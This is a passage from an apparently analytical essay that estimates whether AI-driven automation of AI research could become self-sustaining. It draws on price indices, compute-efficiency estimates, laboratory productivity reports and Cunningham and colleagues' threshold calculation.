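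These figures probably overstate efficiency in Tadepalli's sense because, like Forethought's r, they also include improvements that let AI do new kinds of task.

Estimates based on prices vary even more. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI found that the price of a given performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Such studies track the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) instead builds a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale that combines scores from many benchmarks.

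Zhu finds that the price per token for a given capability fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a logarithmic rate of 0.51. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and the price index did not fall from January to July 2026. If the whole decline came from efficiency, r_E would be about 0.6.

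That number is a weak guide to r_E. The 95 percent interval for the decline runs from 0.11 to 0.89, and the central estimate varies from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on how errors in the capability scale are treated. Some benchmark questions may also have leaked into training data. Leaving out six suspect benchmarks barely changes the ranking of models, but in some versions of the index it lowers the annual rate of decline by 0.4 or more.

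List prices can also move differently from costs. Cheaper hardware lowers prices without making a fixed stock of chips more productive. When chips are scarce, companies can keep prices high even as their software becomes more efficient. A laboratory could measure g_ν far more directly by recording how much computation each version of its models needs for the same research tasks.

### The compute cost of newly automated tasks

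*The Price of Progress* gives some reason to doubt Tadepalli's assumption that all automated tasks need the same compute per human hour replaced. Although the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On the graduate-level science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall.

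Newly reached levels of performance therefore tend to be expensive, but they also get cheaper fastest. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on those science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. If research tasks followed the same pattern, a task that at first needed ten times as much compute as older ones would lose that disadvantage in less than a year.

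A disadvantage that stays the same from one group of new tasks to the next would lower research capacity without changing r_E, but a growing one would be more serious because it would cancel part of the gain in efficiency. If the average compute needed per hour of work replaced rose by 20 percent a year as AI moved on to harder tasks, r_E would fall from 1.07 to about 0.86.

The benchmark data cannot show whether this is happening. The best models may use a lot of computation on questions that a cheaper model could answer, and a laboratory could send those questions to the cheaper one. The benchmark questions also stay the same from year to year, whereas AI research moves on to longer projects.

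Zhu tries to measure the price of a completed task instead of the price of a token, which matters because a model with cheap tokens may use many more of them. The data do not establish that the price per task has fallen. All twelve of Zhu's intervals include zero, and the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also cannot refute the estimate of a 13-fold annual fall, because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

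### What laboratories report about automated research

Companies could settle part of the question by publishing how much compute they use to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share of research spending that goes to this compute. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

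A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so at most 1 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to this use at the start of the year. A laboratory can add automated labour this quickly only while it still has plenty of chips to move from other research.

The growth also makes staff numbers a poorer measure of research effort than they were in the years Tadepalli uses. If automated labour now makes up a significant part of research, g_R is higher than staff growth, and repeating the calculation with 2026 data would overestimate r_E unless that labour were counted.

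Anthropic has disclosed figures on output and productivity. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of the Claude Mythos Preview model estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time.

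None of these figures measures effective compute, X, in researcher-equivalents. The share of compute that AI researchers use doesn't show how much they accomplish. More lines of code may bring little progress if experiments or decisions limit the research. Agents also duplicate one another's work and need people to check it.

An outsider with a reliable figure for productivity would still need to know what share of tasks AI can do to work out X. Suppose a laboratory's research capacity is four times what its staff could achieve alone, and σ is 0.5. If AI can do at least three quarters of the tasks, the chips must be doing the work of three researchers for each human researcher. If AI can do 60 percent of the tasks, they must be doing the work of four. If it can do only slightly more than half, they must be doing the work of a very large number of researchers, most of which adds almost nothing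 because the tasks left to humans limit the total.

### How much a more capable model speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity figures in a separate calibration, which does not require X or the automated share. They ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. In their baseline model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

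(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Doubling training compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

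Those 4.5 points then have to roughly double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score actually raises productivity by about 9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8, and studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

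But the average may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added about 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the response is probably rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a later note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

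Cunningham and colleagues' result looks more pessimistic than Tadepalli's, even though the returns to research in the two calculations are nearly the same, at 1 and 1.07. The main difference is again the period each covers. Tadepalli's returns are for the long run, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use the response that laboratories have seen so far, while people still do many of the tasks. Combining their figures gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

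Both results could therefore be right. A laboratory partway through automation could have a weak loop now and a self-sustaining one later. Alternatively, rapid automation could push the loop past the threshold for a few years, and growth could then fade because r_E is below 1.

The calculations could also differ because one of them uses poor data. Tadepalli's r_C depends on METR's tasks representing real research, and it doesn't measure whether AI has made laboratories more productive. The 9 percent depends on what engineers believe about their own work, and engineering is only part of research.

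Both calculations are very sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below their estimate of 9 percent. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, the rate they cite for small-scale training, the threshold would rise above 40 percent.
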